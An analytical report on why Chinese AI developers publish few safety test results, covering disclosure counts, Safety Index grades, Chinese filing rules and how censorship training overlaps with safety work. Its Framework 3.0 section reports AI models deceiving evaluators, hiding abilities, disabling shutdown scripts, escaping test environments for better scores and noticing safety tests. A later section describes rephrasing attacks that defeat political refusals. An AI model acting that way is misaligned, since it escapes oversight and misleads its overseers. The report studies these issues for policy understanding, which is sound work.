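# Why Chinese AI companies may keep their safety work unpublished

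## What do Chinese AI companies publish about safety, and what might be missing from view?

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangers such as writing abusive text, leaking private data, or helping somebody build a weapon. They can publish the results, usually in a technical report or "system card" released with the model, or keep them in-house. The leading American developers publish a fair amount, while Chinese developers publish very little.

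Chinese AI companies may have little safety work to publish, or they may do more than they show because publishing it would harm them at home, abroad or in the market. The second explanation, the invisible-work hypothesis, holds that these companies do substantially more frontier-safety work than outsiders can see. Frontier-safety work addresses severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deception, and loss of human control.

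Which explanation is right matters to the many people who now have to decide how far to trust a Chinese model. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as Luong reports in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US congressional commission on economic and security relations with China. The companies are also under more pressure than before. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column, Thorbecke (2026) argued that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern.

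### The nine developers

Nine companies lead the AI field in China. Four are large internet firms with revenue from other businesses: Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which makes Doubao; Tencent, which makes Hunyuan; and Baidu, the search company, which makes Ernie. The other five are start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of the GLM models), MiniMax and StepFun. The *LLM History Series*, a set of online teaching notes, makes the same distinction between incumbents with commercial revenue and independent start-ups. A firm with a legal department and a decade of dealings with regulators may have different reasons for not publishing its safety work than a firm that needs its next funding round.

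Chinese AI companies are generally open about their models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's open models, and Luong finds that most now publish their own source code and weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of these "open-weight" models, so outsiders can run any safety test they like. But the download doesn't show which tests the company ran before release, what it found, or whether it changed anything as a result. The puzzle is therefore the fairly narrow one of why companies that release the model itself, often with a long technical report on how they trained it, omit discussion of what could go wrong.

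### Two kinds of safety, one Chinese word

A good deal of confusion about Chinese AI safety comes from running two activities together.

Content safety work aims to stop a model from producing prohibited or harmful text, which in China includes politically prohibited text. Developers do much of this through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, and then test the model with long lists of questions. Frontier safety relies instead on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. A model that refuses every forbidden question on a list may still be able to find a flaw in a bank's software and write the attack if someone words the request as routine maintenance.

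The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so "AI *anquan*" can refer to censorship, data protection, resistance to hackers or the control of a superhuman system. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, uses "safety/security" for this reason. If a Chinese company announced that it had doubled its *anquan* staff, an English reader would learn almost nothing about whether anyone there tests whether its models could help people make bioweapons.

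The scope of a safety benchmark can also change while its label stays the same. The same issue of ChinAI describes a safety benchmark that CAICT, a state research institute for information technology, has maintained since April 2024. The first version included topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which are recognisably frontier-safety concerns despite their odd names. The May 2025 update reported results only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make up facts.

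Chinese law requires content safety work. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. Before launching a service to the public, a provider must submit a safety assessment to the authorities, a procedure called filing. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the question bank for such an assessment at 20,000 to 70,000 items. The questions check that the model answers properly, refuses what it should, and does not refuse ordinary queries.

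Chinese AI companies do a lot of unpublished safety testing, but nearly all of it is content testing, so it doesn't support a hypothesis about frontier safety. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, observers who visited China's main AI conference in the summer of 2026 came away thinking that the labs treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that regulators care more about content than about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. If they are right, a lab that does exactly what its regulator asks will do a lot of safety work, but hardly any of it will concern frontier safety.

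### How many releases come with a safety result

The fullest count of Chinese disclosure comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. Its researchers looked for published safety results on 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Reuters reported the findings in October 2026, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays them.

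SemiAnalysis counted a safety disclosure only if it was a concrete published result that could be tied to a particular version of a model, as Antipov explains in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on a Russian security news site. A general claim that a model is safe did not count. Results on harmful answers, attempts to get round a model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities all qualified.

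| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A safety claim without figures | 10 | 1.2% |
| Safety work known only from press or investor accounts | 3 | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 813 | 94.9% |

Of the 31 releases with a result, nine (1.1% of all releases) had it at or before launch.

Even the 3.6% figure overstates how much the companies publish on frontier safety, because it includes content-safety results. Only four of the nine launch documents dealt with how the model behaves. Antipov reports that only three documents included tests of cyberattack or biological capability, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper evaluation. Chinese law does not yet require frontier developers to run such tests, so the companies that published them did so voluntarily. The published record relevant to the invisible-work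 hypothesis is therefore much closer to three documents than to 31.

The weak part of the percentage is its denominator, the number of releases. The nine companies made 857 releases, or about 95 each, which is well over one a month for the whole period. No company puts out new flagship models that often, so the total must include different sizes and specialised versions of the same model. SemiAnalysis cautions that companies do not all count these variants in the same way. If a company tests one large model thoroughly, publishes the result, and then releases seven smaller versions without comment, it has one result for eight releases. A rival that does and publishes the same testing but releases only the large model would score 100%. This problem most affects comparisons between the large firms and the start-ups, because the number of variants a company releases has as much to do with its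 product range as with its attitude to safety. Counting only flagship models would be a fairer test of companies' safety habits.

The sample's age only partly explains why so few models have published safety results. The count begins in 2021, so it includes models from a time when few developers anywhere published such results, but recent models do only somewhat better. About 7% of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and are nearly all recent, have a published result. This is roughly double the overall rate but still very low.

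Sixteen models got their results only after release, with a median wait of 42 days and a longest wait of 349. (Nine and sixteen make 25, and Antipov's account does not give dates for the other six.) For weeks or months after each of those sixteen releases, an outside observer would have found no results and might have concluded that the company had done no testing. The observer may sometimes have been right, because a company can run its tests after launch, and the publication date does not show when it ran them. The delay also means that a few models from the summer of 2026 may yet get a result. But there are so few results in total that it would take an improbable number of late ones to change the 94.9% much.

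### The Future of Life Institute's grades

A second source, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers fewer companies but many more practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts twice a year to grade leading AI companies on safety. For the summer edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- (0.88 and 0.87 on a scale where an A is worth 4), and DeepSeek received an F (0.47).

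| Domain | Anthropic | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
| Current harms | B- | D- | C- | C- | F | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D- | D- | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D | D | D | D- |
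| Overall | C+ | D+ | D- | D- | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, the domain that bears most directly on frontier safety. It covers dangerous-capability evaluations, trials of how much a model helps a person do harm, and testing by outsiders before release. None of the three had a published safety framework, meaning a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of risk. The reviewers attributed the marks the companies did earn largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership, and described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

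Two of the three Chinese companies rank higher on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, in the middle of the table and well ahead of Meta and xAI. Grades in this domain depend less on what a company chooses to publish, because several indicators are scores on public safety benchmarks, which researchers can run without the company's cooperation. The higher ranking hints at some unpublished work, since somebody trained those models to behave safely. But the benchmarks mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests and gives trustworthy answers, which is close to what Chinese law already requires. Unpublished content-safety work would therefore produce the same pattern even if the companies did no frontier-safety work.

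The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions to learn about practices that public documents miss. Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not, and neither did xAI or the French company Mistral. Answering did little for Z.ai's grade, which was a hundredth of a point above Alibaba Cloud's. The Future of Life Institute publishes the answers in full, so a company that wants to keep its test results from the public has the same motive to leave them out of the survey.

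Some objections to the index as a measure of Chinese firms are fair. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Such a panel will mark down a company that never mentions these risks. The institute also acknowledged in the index's summer 2025 edition that self-governance and information-sharing, two of the norms on which it scores companies, are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It has since tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation in each domain, so that they do not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of public documentation.

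The remark about culture can explain only so much, though, because xAI and Mistral also failed. Mistral came last, behind DeepSeek, even though it is based in Europe, which has some of the strictest AI rules in the world. Neither company works under Chinese censorship or files its models with Beijing. A company can evidently have a very poor public record for ordinary reasons, so an explanation of Chinese silence that appeals only to Chinese conditions deserves a little suspicion.

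### Disclosure is not the same thing as work

SemiAnalysis and the Future of Life Institute both started from what companies have made public. In SemiAnalysis's table, a company that ran no dangerous-capability tests would look the same as one that ran fifty and published none of the results. China Economic Review notes that the companies could have conducted tests privately. The institute says its reviewers have difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice when grading companies, because companies control what they disclose.

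Testing can also be missing from the record even when no company hides it. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for a round of assessments in June and July 2026, with certificates to follow, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The institute's earlier tests found high risks in Chinese models, but most of the results it reported do not identify the model. A rule that a result must match a specific model would exclude those results, even though they came from tests of real products.

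Both sources are snapshots as well. Neither takes in the policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026, for instance.

The invisible-work hypothesis therefore remains open, but it is rather vague. The claim is that companies do "substantially more than outsiders can see", which is an easy standard to meet when outsiders can see about three documents. Half a dozen private tests, spread over nine companies and several years, would triple the record, yet the companies would still be doing very little safety work. Splitting the hypothesis into three versions of increasing strength makes it more precise.

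The weak version of the claim is that some unpublished frontier-safety tests exist. One solid case would establish it, and an evaluation that DeepSeek reportedly ran and never published may be such a case. The weak version is likely true, because engineers who build a model that writes software will at some point wonder whether it can break into computer systems.

According to the middle version, companies test frontier models systematically. They check each major model against a set list of severe risks before release, and somebody has the authority to act on a bad result. A single experiment would not be enough to show this. Better evidence would be the same kind of test repeated from model to model, staff whose job is to run the tests, or a launch that a company delayed because of the results. This version matters most to anyone deciding whether to rely on a Chinese model, because occasional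 testing gives no protection against the models that weren't tested.

The strong version of this view is that Chinese companies' unpublished safety work rivals that of the leading American labs. Those labs set a beatable standard, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got only a C+ for risk assessment. But for the claim to be true, nearly all of the gap between a C+ and an F would have to come from differences in what companies publish. Several Chinese companies would also have to be running large safety programmes, with the people and computing power these need, while keeping almost all of it out of view.

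A company may publish nothing about frontier testing because it has done none. A company that has done some might keep it unpublished for four reasons. First, it may submit its safety assessments to the authorities, with neither side expecting the public to read them. Second, an honest account of how it trains its model to refuse requests would also show which political subjects it trains the model to avoid, and censorship may make that hard to publish. Third, admitting that its model could help with a cyberattack may draw scrutiny from officials in both Beijing and Washington. Fourth, writing up tests may take time away from the next release, and the main readers may be competitors.

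## Do Chinese rules keep safety tests confidential?

Chinese AI companies do give the government test results that the public never sees. But confidentiality could explain the missing frontier-safety results only if the government collected such results or the law stopped companies from publishing them, and there is little evidence of either.

### How a chatbot gets its filing number

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content and generative AI, issued the measures with six other government bodies in July 2023. Article 17 applies the duty to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the Chinese public.

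The company first tests the model or pays an outside firm to do it. It then sends the provincial office of the CAC an application form, a self-assessment report, its user agreement, the rules its data labellers followed, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials access to the model so they can ask it their own questions. If the provincial office approves, it sends the file to the CAC in Beijing, which can test the model again.

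Applicants may learn little from the official tests. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a CAC team had audited the company's model at its office. The model failed the first time, for reasons unclear to the company. It passed on the second attempt, after guesswork and conversations with other firms. The process took months.

Each successful application gets one line in a public table, which lists the model's name, the company, its location and the date. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024. It doesn't publish scores, so readers can't tell whether a model passed easily or barely.

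### What the model has to pass

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC that writes the technical safety standards for AI, set out the tests in a document of February 2024, TC260-003. These were its minimums:

| Part of the test | Size of the list or bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 | – | – |
| Questions likely to draw a harmful answer | 2,000 | 1,000 | 90% of answers acceptable |
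| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The national standard in force since November 2025 builds on that document. The Standardization Administration of China kept the 90% pass mark and the 31 risk categories that an acceptable answer must avoid, but put the assessment methods in an appendix marked "for reference". Companies must also reject any training data source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content, and must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. The backdoor inspection is the closest to frontier safety of the standard's rules on training and output.

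*TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance guide from Tech Jacks Solutions, notes that the standard is formally a recommendation. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. But one stated purpose of the standard is to support filing, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to meet the pass mark. Four of the nine leading developers (Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax) also helped draft the standard, so they should know what it requires.

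### Who has to keep quiet

Most of what a company files isn't public because no rule requires anyone to publish it. Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires providers to disclose the "users, occasions and purposes" their service is meant for. TC260's 2024 document added the service's limitations and some summary information about the model. Neither list includes the self-assessment report or its scores. A company has a good reason to withhold the test questions, since developers could train their models on them, but that reason doesn't apply to the results.

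Officials have a duty of confidentiality. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, institutions and staff who take part in safety assessments and inspections "shall keep confidential" any state secrets, trade secrets, private matters and personal information they learn of. Article 29 of the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms imposes a similar duty. These provisions largely protect the company. An official who leaked Moonshot's test results could be breaching Article 19, but Moonshot could publish the same results without breaching it.

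The law most likely to bind a company to silence is the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which the legislature revised in 2024. Article 2 defines state secrets as matters of national security and interest, "determined in accordance with statutory procedures", that only a limited group may know for a limited time. Article 13 includes secret matters in science and technology. A company's routine test of its own chatbot, even one with an embarrassing result, becomes a state secret only if someone with the authority to classify it does so. A test could well be classified if a ministry commissioned it to find out whether a model can break into the software that runs the power grid. Article 64 also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are unclassified materials from their official duties that would do some harm if released. This could cover the CAC's own test records.

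The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, is a more plausible reason to keep safety tests confidential. Article 4 covers illegally supplying foreign organisations with "documents, data, materials or items" related to national security, whether or not they are classified. A cautious company lawyer might advise against publishing how well a model attacks Chinese networks, but would have much less reason to worry about its score on a standard set of biology questions.

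Companies' behaviour is also evidence that no general ban exists. Z.ai included tests of dangerous capabilities in a launch document for one of its main models, which it is unlikely to have done if Chinese law forbade publishing them.

### Software flaws have their own rules

One set of Chinese rules directly restricts the publication of technical findings. Three government bodies, including the CAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued the Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect in September 2021. Article 7 requires a company that learns of a security flaw in its own product to report it to the ministry's vulnerability platform "within two days". Article 9 bars people and organisations that find a flaw from publishing it before the product's maker has provided a fix, unless the maker and the authorities have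 assessed the case first. It also bars them from giving details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the maker.

Whether the 2021 rules cover AI models depends on what counts as a flaw. The rules apply to network products, "including hardware and software", and do not mention AI. They plainly cover an error that lets an intruder take over the server running a model, since that is an ordinary software vulnerability. A prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions is a borderline case. An official could argue that the rules apply, because TC260's latest guidance uses the same Chinese word as the rules, *loudong*, for weaknesses in models that attackers exploit with malicious instructions. Dangerous-capability evaluations look for problems such as a model's knowledge of virology, and it would be a stretch to call that knowledge a vulnerability, because the model is working as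 built.

The borderline case is harder for open-weight models, because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. If a successful attack on the model's restrictions counts as a vulnerability, and nobody may publish it before there is a fix, it is unclear when publication would become legal. The developer could perhaps call the next version the fix. It might reasonably withhold the wording of an attack, but it could still publish how often such attacks succeed.

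### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

The best-known dispute over reporting a flaw began twelve weeks after the rules took effect. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately told the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit, about a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number of programs. Attackers could take control of a server just by getting it to record a short line of text. Apache's volunteers worked on a fix for two weeks, and the flaw became public on 9 December. The Chinese industry ministry said it received a report that same day from a cybersecurity organisation.

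Reuters reported on 22 December, citing the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information on cyber threats. The ministry complained that the company had not reported the flaw to it in time. Alibaba Cloud replied that its engineer had followed normal industry practice and that it had not at first understood how serious the flaw was.

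People often overstate how strongly the case shows that Chinese companies get punished for being open about security. Alibaba Cloud had published nothing. It had written privately to Apache, which could repair the software. The 2021 rules allow this even when the recipients are abroad, but the ministry objected to being left out. The company lost a partnership, with no reported fine. A company that told the ministry and Apache on the same day would probably have avoided the penalty.

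The case does show that the ministry wants to hear early about flaws that an attacker could use, and that it is willing to embarrass a very large company over this. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated Log4j in 2022, worried that rules like these could give Beijing knowledge of flaws before anyone has fixed them. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent would be testing a model that finds new flaws in other people's software. The developer would then have a list of vulnerabilities and good reason to report them privately before publishing anything about the model. That could delay a cyber evaluation or reduce its detail, but it gives no reason to hide tests for biological weapons or deception.

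### Could frontier-safety results go through the filing system?

The filing system is poorly suited to dangerous-capability evaluations, though a company can include one in its filing. The authorities could probably also request one, since Article 19 lets them ask for explanations of training data and algorithms and for any necessary technical support.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory therefore doesn't have to file its most powerful internal model, even though a model can deceive its developers or escape their control before any customer sees it. Officials also test models by sampling answers to written questions and counting the acceptable ones, which can't show whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. To learn that, testers have to give the model tools and a practice network and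 see how far it gets.

The list of risks also leaves out frontier safety. The 31 categories in TC260's 2024 document cover prohibited political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services. The document's introduction asked providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but no test accompanied this request. The introduction to the 2025 standard has no such passage, so frontier safety seems to have become less prominent in the text that companies have to work through.

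Informal contact is a more plausible route. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of forecasts about how Beijing would handle a Chinese model with strong hacking abilities, describes regular informal communication between developers and regulators. One contributor expects a developer to mention such abilities privately and seek approval before release. The same contributor says the government does not seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities, and notes that Moonshot released Kimi K3 without apparent close scrutiny. These are an outside analyst's impressions. If they are right, a company might have told an official about a worrying result without any outsider knowing. That could account for a few unpublished tests but hardly for systematic testing, because regulators who don't ask for such tests give companies no reason to run them.

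SemiAnalysis reached a blunter conclusion about the formal rules: a Chinese laboratory can satisfy every one of them without ever running a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### Framework 3.0 and the other changes of 2026

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as already preparing for some of the dangers researchers at Anthropic warn about. TC260 released the third version of its guidance on AI risk on 14 September, the day that article appeared.

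Much of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) would fit in an American lab's safety report. It lists models that acquire computer access without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, and of others that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. It also considers whether AI that improves itself could escape human control. Some of these concerns already apply to Chinese models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

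Little in the framework suggests that Beijing wants safety work kept secret. TC260 lists transparency among its aims and says one weakness of closed models is that outsiders struggle to audit their safeguards.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark. In the Chinese version of the interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen says that companies should meet the framework themselves first because regulators can measure them against it. This pressure could lead companies to run frontier tests that no law requires. But the framework was three months old in December 2026, so it can't explain years of missing results before then.

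Officials have also described the testing system they want. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system combining companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could one day hold a large body of confidential frontier-safety work, but it does not sound finished. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical support centre, says in the same report that China urgently needs routine professional testing to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. If regulators still lack routine tests of safeguards, they are unlikely to have a large collection of confidential bioweapons evaluations.

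The year's other measures add no duty to test for dangerous capabilities either. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger AI risk monitoring and safety oversight but doesn't require developers to run any tests. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark to address risks including data leaks and hallucinations. According to ChinAI, the state research institute CAICT planned to publicise the results of its summer assessments, which suggests that officials don't regard safety tests as inherently confidential.

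Chinese regulators may still impose tighter secrecy. ChinaTalk cites a July Reuters report that they were considering whether to bar the most powerful future models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. These options concern access to the models, so a company could in principle withhold a model and still publish its test results.

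## Would publishing safety work expose censorship training?

Chinese law leaves companies largely free to publish their own test results, but they may have other reasons not to. A Chinese developer has to stop its model from explaining how to build a bomb and from challenging the Communist Party's rule. It tends to use the same methods for both, so an honest account of one could reveal much about the other. This is an inference from how companies do the work, not something they have admitted.

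### How political limits get into a chatbot

A developer can restrict a model at several points, starting with the text it learns from. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* quotes a CAC account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, during which the start-up BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. Decades of censorship have also removed much material about protests from the Chinese internet, so some of the filtering happens before the developer collects any text.

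The developer then trains the model to refuse certain questions, and can also train it to give a preferred answer on set topics. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and replied that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law". In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues call this "information guidance" and distinguish it from censorship, which only withholds information. They found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the guidance.

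The last layer is a filter around the deployed service, separate from the model. In *The answers that disappear*, a test of nine models in November 2026, AIthropology Lab asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The screen showed the model finding 29 results, opening five pages and starting to summarise them. Twice during the test, text appeared and then vanished. Filters also affect business customers who connect their own software to a model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models will help with propaganda, found that Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China.

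### The same lists, staff and classifiers

The national standard lists political and ordinary harms together, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. The China Media Project, a research group, examined sample test questions sold as a supplement to the standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as a possible threat to national unity. A company that tests its model this way will probably have its results on Taiwan and racial discrimination in the same spreadsheet.

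The same people may also write both safety and censorship tests. Yu, who compared four Chinese chatbots for ChinaTalk in early 2024, noted that DeepSeek had described a twenty-person group writing test cases for different safety categories. The company's safety data included "various sensitive topics". Regulators also group the two kinds of work together. The CAC credited companies in its 2025 campaign with getting better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

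Alibaba has published the clearest example of a shared tool. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier, a separate model that reads a user's request or a chatbot's answer and labels it safe, controversial or unsafe. The classifier sorts harmful text into nine categories, including violence, self-harm and "Politically Sensitive Topics".

The Qwen team then used the classifier to train a small chatbot. Answers labeled unsafe by the classifier scored at most -10, and refusals scored at most -5. A second model scored all other answers for helpfulness. Training pushed the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of its answers that an outside classifier rated safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1%, while its refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3%.

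The prompts in this experiment came from a public collection of harmful requests, so it was not censorship training. But the method penalizes answers in every category the same way. A company that applied it to a broader set of prompts would be using a single score to train its model on both bombs and politics, and could not fully explain that score without mentioning both.

Censorship and safety restrictions look more separate inside the finished models. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) compared models' internal activity patterns for politically sensitive questions and harmful requests. The patterns were almost unrelated in small models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, while a Z.ai model gave mixed results. The overlap may therefore lie mostly in how companies organise the work, and with some effort they could separate the two in a report.

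### What a US-style report would give away

If a Chinese company published an American-style safety report, only some parts would reveal its political rules.

| Item in the report | What the Chinese version would contain | Reveals political rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | The 31 categories of the national standard | Barely, since the standard is public |
| Sample prompts | Questions on Taiwan or Xinjiang beside questions on fraud and drugs | Yes |
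| Overall refusal rate | One percentage | No |
| Refusal rates by category | How often the model declines political questions, and how often it fails to | Yes |
| Training data | Excluded sources, blocked keywords, approved answers | Yes, in the most detail |
| Filters around the service | What they block and how | Yes |
| Cyber and biology capability tests | Hacking exercises, questions on virology | No |

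Suppose the company tests its model on 1,000 forbidden prompts, 600 about ordinary harms and 400 about politics. The model refuses 540 of the ordinary ones (90%) and 392 of the political ones (98%), or 93.2% overall. Publishing only the overall rate would reveal nothing about censorship, but any competent reader would ask what the prompts were. Publishing the two rates separately would show that the model protects the Party more reliably than it protects the public. The company could also publish only the 90% and state that it covers ordinary harms. Anyone who knows the Chinese standard would notice that the political category was missing but would learn nothing new from that.

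A company can keep its political rules out of a safety report by cutting a few rows from a table. But it would lose some credibility, because outsiders already suspect that censorship inflates Chinese models' safety scores. *InfoOps Bench* tested this with 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as the claim that Taiwan is independent in practice. It concluded that part of the apparent caution of two Chinese labs' models came from political censorship rather than an ability to recognise harm.

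### Companies steer by different amounts

All the major Chinese companies work under the same rules, yet their models answer political questions quite differently. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's 32% and Z.ai's ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. ChatGLM's rate may be low partly because Z.ai released that version before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023.

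Refusals are only one form of censorship. Frank had human reviewers classify 128 Chinese-language answers, 32 from each of four small models. An answer could fall into more than one class.

| Model | Accurate | Party propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Z.ai) | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
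| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is very large for two companies with the same regulator. The DeepSeek row is weaker evidence about DeepSeek's own choices because the company made that small model by further training one of Alibaba's.

Later Qwen models refuse fewer sensitive questions and do more steering in their answers. Frank found that Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused a quarter of sensitive questions in Chinese, while two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and received the maximum steering score from an automated judge. The scoring rule in the Qwen3Guard experiment would produce the same pattern, because a model that loses points for both forbidden answers and refusals does best by giving an acceptable answer. But there is no evidence that Alibaba trained the newer models this way.

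*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by changing only the place in a request. Moonshot's Kimi helped organise a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) together refused 86% of requests set in China and 24% of otherwise identical requests set in a foreign country. The figures for four American models were 23% and 0%. The Chinese models also refused many requests to mobilise people in *support* of the government.

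Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence that Chinese models are stricter about politics than about other harms. The difference was 18 percentage points larger for the Chinese models than for the American ones, but this was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, based on visits to several of the companies in 2026, reports that models from Z.ai and Moonshot were more willing to discuss subjects such as human rights, while those from Alibaba and DeepSeek kept closer to the Party's values. It tentatively attributes the difference more to company culture than to the CAC, which one contact described as fairly hands-off for now. Meetings at Z.ai and Moonshot took place over pizza or fried fish, whereas Alibaba is a huge firm with a bureaucracy used to political control. DeepSeek's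 models became visibly stricter after China's leaders endorsed the company.

This ranking is rough. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes a response from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash stating plainly that China violates human rights. But when the China Media Project asked an earlier Z.ai model about Taiwan's democratisation, the answer was that there was no such thing. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies and found none entirely free of official guidance.

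### Embarrassment at home and abroad

Chinese law requires political training, the CAC boasts of it, and Yu describes how the security company Qihoo 360 showed off its keyword filter at a product launch in 2023. Revealing that the training exists would therefore not embarrass anyone in Beijing, but evidence that it fails could cause trouble.

A proper safety report describes failures. Liu and colleagues used an automated search for new wordings to get the Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the political requests they had first refused in English. If a company published a similar figure about its own chatbot, it would be telling the CAC, which can fine companies or shut them down, that users can get around most of its political refusals by rephrasing their requests. Its sample prompts would also publish forbidden claims under the company's name.

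A company that does little to steer its model's political answers has more to lose from publishing. If the CAC leaves much of the detail to the companies, Z.ai and Moonshot benefit when nobody publishes a comparison. China Chatbot found companies working as fast as they could until they got "a tap on the shoulder". A Z.ai report showing that its model rarely refuses political questions might prompt such a warning.

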